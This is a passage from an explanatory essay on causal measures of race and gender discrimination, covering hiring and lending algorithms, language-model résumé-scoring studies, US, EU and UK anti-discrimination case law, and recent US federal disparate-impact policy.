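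The experiments also do not capture effects through mediators, such as the career breaks in the invented program. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to include these effects by making the résumés resemble the population. They used American census and survey data to generate 60,884 résumés for five occupations, so that education, experience, names and home states were related to gender and race roughly as they are in reality. Models then scored each résumé from 0 to 100. Yu and colleagues divide the total effect of gender or race into effects through qualifications, effects through proxies (name and state), and direct effects. Swapping names would reveal only part of this total.

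One study examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, attribute and résumé format. In 53 of them, qualifications and proxies both had significant effects. In six, the direct and indirect effects had opposite signs and the total effect was indistinguishable from zero.

This approach brings back some of the difficulties of recorded data, because the researchers have to estimate the three parts with statistical models. The résumés in 80 of the combinations did not state gender or race or include a photo, yet 49 of these combinations showed a significant direct effect. Yu and colleagues infer that the models detected the attribute from clues such as names and used it in their scores. But the researchers had already counted names as a mediator, and a model that receives only the résumé can respond to gender only through what the résumé contains. A likelier explanation is that they sorted variables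 with many values into broad groups before estimating the effects. If they did this to names, the model received the exact name while the estimate used only its group, and the "direct" effect would include any influence of names that the groups didn't capture.

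## From a non-zero effect to a finding of discrimination

Researchers who find a non-zero effect of race or gender often call it discrimination or bias. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, for example, write that race "actually causes higher risk scores" in COMPAS and treat this as proof that the tool is racially biased. They also cite the 2019 paper by Khademi and colleagues as evidence that COMPAS wrongly rates Black people as high risk, although that paper studied incomes and police stops and used no COMPAS data.

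The step from effect to discrimination relies on two premises:

1. A decision discriminates against a person by race if their race made the decision worse for them, and not otherwise.
2. A non-zero average effect shows that race made decisions worse for somebody.

A finding of discrimination relies only on the "if" part of the first premise. The "not otherwise" part clears a decision-maker when race made no difference. Philosophers mostly defend this second part. Mossé and colleagues, for instance, say that a person suffers direct racial discrimination *only if* her race caused her worse treatment, which leaves open what else is required.

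### The but-for test

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat people worse "because of" their race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court read these words as a but-for test. In a passage that Mossé and colleagues quote, it told judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". In the notation used here, a woman rejected for a job has a claim if her Y(1) differs from her Y(0).

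Earlier that year, in *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media*, a Black-owned television company argued that Comcast had refused to carry its channels because of race. It sued under the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which guarantees the same right to make contracts regardless of race. A lower court had let the case proceed because race might have played some role in the refusal. The Supreme Court unanimously held instead that the company had to show it would have got the contract but for race.

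American law does not consistently follow the first premise, though. Since Congress amended Title VII in 1991, an employee can establish discrimination by showing that race was a motivating factor, even if the employer would have made the same decision anyway. In that case the employer avoids paying damages, but the decision still counts as discrimination even though race made no difference to the outcome.

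Race or sex can also have an effect without unlawful discrimination. When a theater hires only women to play female roles, gender has a large effect on hiring, but Title VII allows this if sex is a genuine requirement of the job. Race can never be such a requirement, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department lawyers who advise federal agencies.

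Some scholars reject the but-for test because they think nobody can change race or sex while leaving everything else as it was. In 2020 the philosopher Robin Dembroff and colleagues suggested that a claim of discrimination explains a decision by what a social category consists of, rather than by a cause. Suppose a firm fires a woman for having short hair. On this view, the norm that women should have long hair is part of what it means to be a woman in that society, and the firm enforced it. Mossé and colleagues reply that this is still a causal claim, but about the norm rather than her membership of the category. She would have kept her job if she had been a man, and also if the norm had not existed. FACE measures only the effect of category membership.

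### When a practice is the cause

The European Union's directive on racial equality recognises indirect discrimination, which does not require the person's own attribute to have made any difference. It occurs when a neutral rule puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

In 2015, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the directive to CHEZ, a Bulgarian electricity company. CHEZ had put the meters in a mainly Roma district about six meters up on poles, where residents could not read them, but elsewhere it put them at about 1.7 meters. The Court held that a shopkeeper who was not Roma could still bring a claim. Her meter would have been at the same height if she had been Roma, and the meters of Roma residents who would have lived there whatever their ethnicity would have been at the same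 height if they had not been Roma. A researcher who changed one person's ethnicity at a time would therefore find no effect.

In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a test that civil servants had to pass for promotion. Ethnic-minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The court held that the candidates did not have to explain the difference and only had to show that the requirement to pass the test caused the disadvantage.

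American disparate-impact law asks a similar causal question. The Office of Legal Counsel sets out the three steps that Title VII has prescribed since 1991. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, the employer then shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity, and the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. The cause in the first step is the practice, not the attribute. If "on" means that the employer uses the practice and "off" that it does not, the effect is

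$$\big[P(Y^{on}=1 \mid A=1) - P(Y^{on}=1 \mid A=0)\big] - \big[P(Y^{off}=1 \mid A=1) - P(Y^{off}=1 \mid A=0)\big]$$

The hiring program that rejects anyone with a career break of more than a year interviewed 35% of women and 45% of men. If half of the people with such breaks would have passed the skills test, the program would have interviewed 50% of each group without the rule, so the rule causes the whole 10-point gap. FACE is zero when the file is held fixed, but the women can still establish the first step of a disparate-impact claim.

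But the rule produces a gap only because more women than men have taken career breaks, so the unequal breaks are also a but-for cause. The Office of Legal Counsel says that the practice itself, "not external factors or other employer practices", must have caused the disparity. An employer could argue that it did not create the difference in career breaks. The formula can't settle this dispute, because the gap disappears if either cause is removed.

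### From an average to a person

A non-zero average effect, if the estimate is sound, shows that race or gender affected somebody's outcome, but not whose. The Supreme Court faced this problem in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases by David Baldus and colleagues. After adjustment for 39 other variables, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times higher when the victim was white. (The Court's opinion misstated this as "4.3 times as likely".) The Court assumed that the study was valid but ruled against McCleskey, five to four, because the study did not show that anyone had acted with a discriminatory purpose in his case.

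The two-branch bank shows how weak the inference to one person can be even when the estimate is exact. At branch 2 the bank refused 640 women, between 80 and 240 of them because of their gender. For a woman chosen at random from the 640, the probability is between 12.5% and 37.5%. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and hers is not, although the bank certainly discriminated against dozens of women like her. The lower limit is

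$$1 - \frac{P(\text{refused as a man})}{P(\text{refused as a woman})}$$

which reaches one half only when being a woman at least doubles the chance of refusal.

American courts have dealt with this partly by moving the burden of proof. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government combined statistics on a trucking company's long-distance drivers with more than 40 specific accounts of discrimination. The Supreme Court held that once the government has proved a general practice of discrimination, courts should presume that each rejected applicant was a victim unless the employer shows otherwise. At the two-branch bank, this rule would help the women who were refused because of their gender, but also many whom the bank would have refused anyway.

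In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the justices were less willing to rely on averages. Lawyers for about 1.5 million women presented regressions showing pay and promotion gaps in each region. The Court replied that a regional gap might come from a few stores, and refused to let the women sue together. The variation Kline and colleagues found among employers suggests this can happen, but doesn't show that it happened at Wal-Mart.

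Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, define fairness without using averages. They imagine a regulator who has to certify a bank's lending software. The bank discloses the inputs and lets the regulator submit cases, but keeps the rest secret. The bank can ask the regulator to treat variables such as salary as "allowed" by arguing that it can't lend sensibly without them. The software is fair if, with the allowed variables fixed, changing a sensitive variable never changes the decision for any applicant, so a single counterexample is enough to fail it.

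In the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues, the average effect for GPT-3.5-turbo was only 2.1 percentage points, but the two names got different answers in 1,396 pairs. Under Chockler and Halpern's much stricter definition, each of these pairs is a case of unfairness, whichever name the model preferred. For a deterministic program, this definition is the but-for test applied to every applicant.

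When applied to a language model, the strict but-for test has a weakness that the average effect does not. Yang and colleagues found that harmless rewordings can also change a model's answer, so race would count as a cause of a rejection under the test even if removing a comma might also have reversed it.

Swapping the attribute also fails to detect proxies that the program treats as separate inputs. Chockler and Halpern give the example of software that learns from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. If the regulator changes only the applicant's religion, the holidays stay the same, and so does the decision. They therefore add a second test, which checks whether any combination of variables that are not allowed reveals a sensitive one:

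$$\frac{|P(X=x) - P(X=x \mid Y'=y')|}{sd(X)} < \varepsilon$$

Here X is the sensitive variable, Y′ is a set of inputs and ε is a threshold that the regulator chooses. If women make up half of all applicants but 70% of those who follow certain blogs, the result is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the bank would fail at a threshold of 0.1. The regulator has to repeat the test on the inputs combined with the allowed variables, because two inputs that don't predict gender separately can predict it together. For example, pet ownership might be equally common among men and women but be associated with a high salary only among men.

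### Controls and size

A direct effect depends on the variables the researcher adjusts for, and that choice can decide a lawsuit. In Students for Fair Admissions' case against Harvard, one disputed variable was the "personal rating", a score that admissions officers gave for qualities such as kindness and courage. Asian American applicants scored lower on it on average. Being Asian American had no statistically significant effect on admission when the model included the rating, but it had a significant negative effect of a fraction of a percentage point when the model left the rating out. Including the rating risked included-variable bias if prejudice had lowered Asian American applicants' scores, while omitting it risked omitted-variable bias if the scores reflected real differences that showed in essays and references. The trial judge accepted the model with the rating and found no intentional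 discrimination against Asian Americans.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who mention this case, argue that such disputes reflect a general confusion. Researchers treat measuring the whole effect of perceiving someone's race and measuring disparate treatment as the same aim. But if a prosecutor assumes that Black defendants are poor, that assumption is part of the whole effect, and a researcher who wants to measure that effect should not adjust for it. Adjusting for poverty makes sense only if the researcher has already decided that treating people differently for being poor is not racial discrimination. That is a moral or legal judgement, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that researchers present it as a technical one.

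Statistical significance doesn't show whether an effect is large enough to matter. Suppose an online retailer receives 200,000 applications from each gender and interviews 20.0% of the men and 19.6% of the women. The gap is more than three standard errors, which would satisfy the Supreme Court's old guideline of "two or three standard deviations". But women's interview rate is 98% of men's, and many people would consider that difference too small to justify a lawsuit, even though it means 800 fewer interviews for women. Now suppose a small firm interviews 10 of 20 men and 5 of 20 women. The gap is 25 percentage points, but it is less than two standard errors. A court that required significance would have to dismiss the case against the small firm while allowing the one against the retailer to proceed.

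### What a zero effect leaves open

Bareinboim and Plecko call a measure of discrimination "admissible" if it is always zero when the causal path it stands for is absent. The natural direct effect is admissible, so if the diagram is right and the effect is not zero, there must be a direct path from gender to the decision. A zero effect does not show that the path is absent, because the path's effects can cancel.

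Under American law, such cancellation does little to protect employers from liability. In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court considered an employer who fires women for being insufficiently feminine and men for being insufficiently masculine. This employer's FACE could be zero, since it might treat men and women equally as groups, but the Court said that firing both doubles the employer's liability, because Title VII protects individuals.

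The Court had reached a similar conclusion about disparate impact in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut used a written test as the first step towards promotion to supervisor, and 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates. The justices held that this favorable final result was no defense against the claims of Black employees who had failed the test.

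A direct effect can also be zero because earlier discrimination shaped the mediators. Duke Power, the employer in *Griggs*, required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. The Court cited census figures showing that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school in 1960, compared with 12% of Black men. If the company treated everyone with a diploma alike, the effect of race after adjusting for schooling would have been zero. The justices noted that Black workers had long received an inferior education in segregated schools, and ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to job performance.

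### What the rules in force measure

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides it by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The employer must publish the impact ratios, but the law sets no minimum for them.

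For the program that rejects career breaks, the ratio for women is 35/45, or 0.78. That ratio would alert applicants to a problem that swapping the gender in their files would miss. But the bank that refused 40% of men and 40% of women would have a perfect ratio of 1, although it was harsher on women with higher incomes. The auditor adjusts for nothing, so the result is a raw gap expressed as a ratio.

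The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four agencies adopted in 1978, use the same kind of ratio, and a value below four-fifths is the usual warning sign. An employer whose test has an adverse impact is expected to validate it, for example by showing that scores predict job performance. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of validation study.

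None of these rules uses an average causal effect, and no court appears to have adopted FACE or FACT by name, but courts have relied on similar estimates. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the Supreme Court accepted that regressions of salary on race, education, tenure and job title could help prove discrimination, even though they left out some possible influences. In the Harvard case, the experts reported average marginal effects, which are calculated by predicting everyone's outcome twice. The same calculation turns a logistic regression into an estimate of FACE.

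The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023 because the university used race in admissions at all. The majority cited a finding that this had reduced the number of Asian Americans admitted by 11.1%. That figure is also a causal effect, but of Harvard's policy rather than of an applicant's race.

### Federal policy since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, directing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). The Justice Department quotes the order's claim that disparate-impact liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination when groups have different results.

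Agencies then began to withdraw their own rules. They had long interpreted Title VI of the 1964 Act, which forbids racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money, to cover disparate impact. The Justice Department removed this interpretation from its regulations in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026) and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule with the same purpose at the health department. These changes largely close off disparate-impact claims under Title VI, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue over such regulations.

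In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's April 2026 change now faces two lawsuits (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). The Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases in August, arguing that they exceed its authority and push companies to make decisions based on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

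Employment is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and no agency can repeal a statute. The Office of Legal Counsel instead reinterpreted the provision on 9 June 2026. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to consider race to avoid unequal results. On its reading, disparate impact is only a way to detect practices that are likely to be intentional discrimination. Employers would need only to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores would be presumed job related. Workers would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one.

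This opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a new law, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Workers can still bring their own disparate-impact claims under Title VII and state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC before the change of policy, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that these provisions also cover AI hiring tools.

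Federal enforcement has nevertheless shrunk. Walk (2026), in the Human Rights Watch report *Remedies Abandoned*, found that the EEOC had its lowest staffing in more than 40 years and that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost about 75% of its attorneys. In October 2026 the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It also asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The government had already removed all references to the Guidelines from its own personnel regulations on 31 July, but NT Lakis expects this to have little practical effect on private employers (*OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*).

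The EEOC has also voted, 2–1, to propose ending the reports in which employers give the race and sex of their workers. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the reports remain compulsory until the agency issues a final rule. Without these reports, outsiders would find it harder to calculate even a raw gap.

If courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, a total effect of race that runs through schools, policing or other employers' pay would be weak evidence of discrimination, since the defendant did not create those disparities. An effect that remains among people with the same qualifications would still be useful, because the Office accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. Under this reading, the adjusted estimates that Khademi and colleagues report would therefore be stronger evidence than the total effect in their definition.
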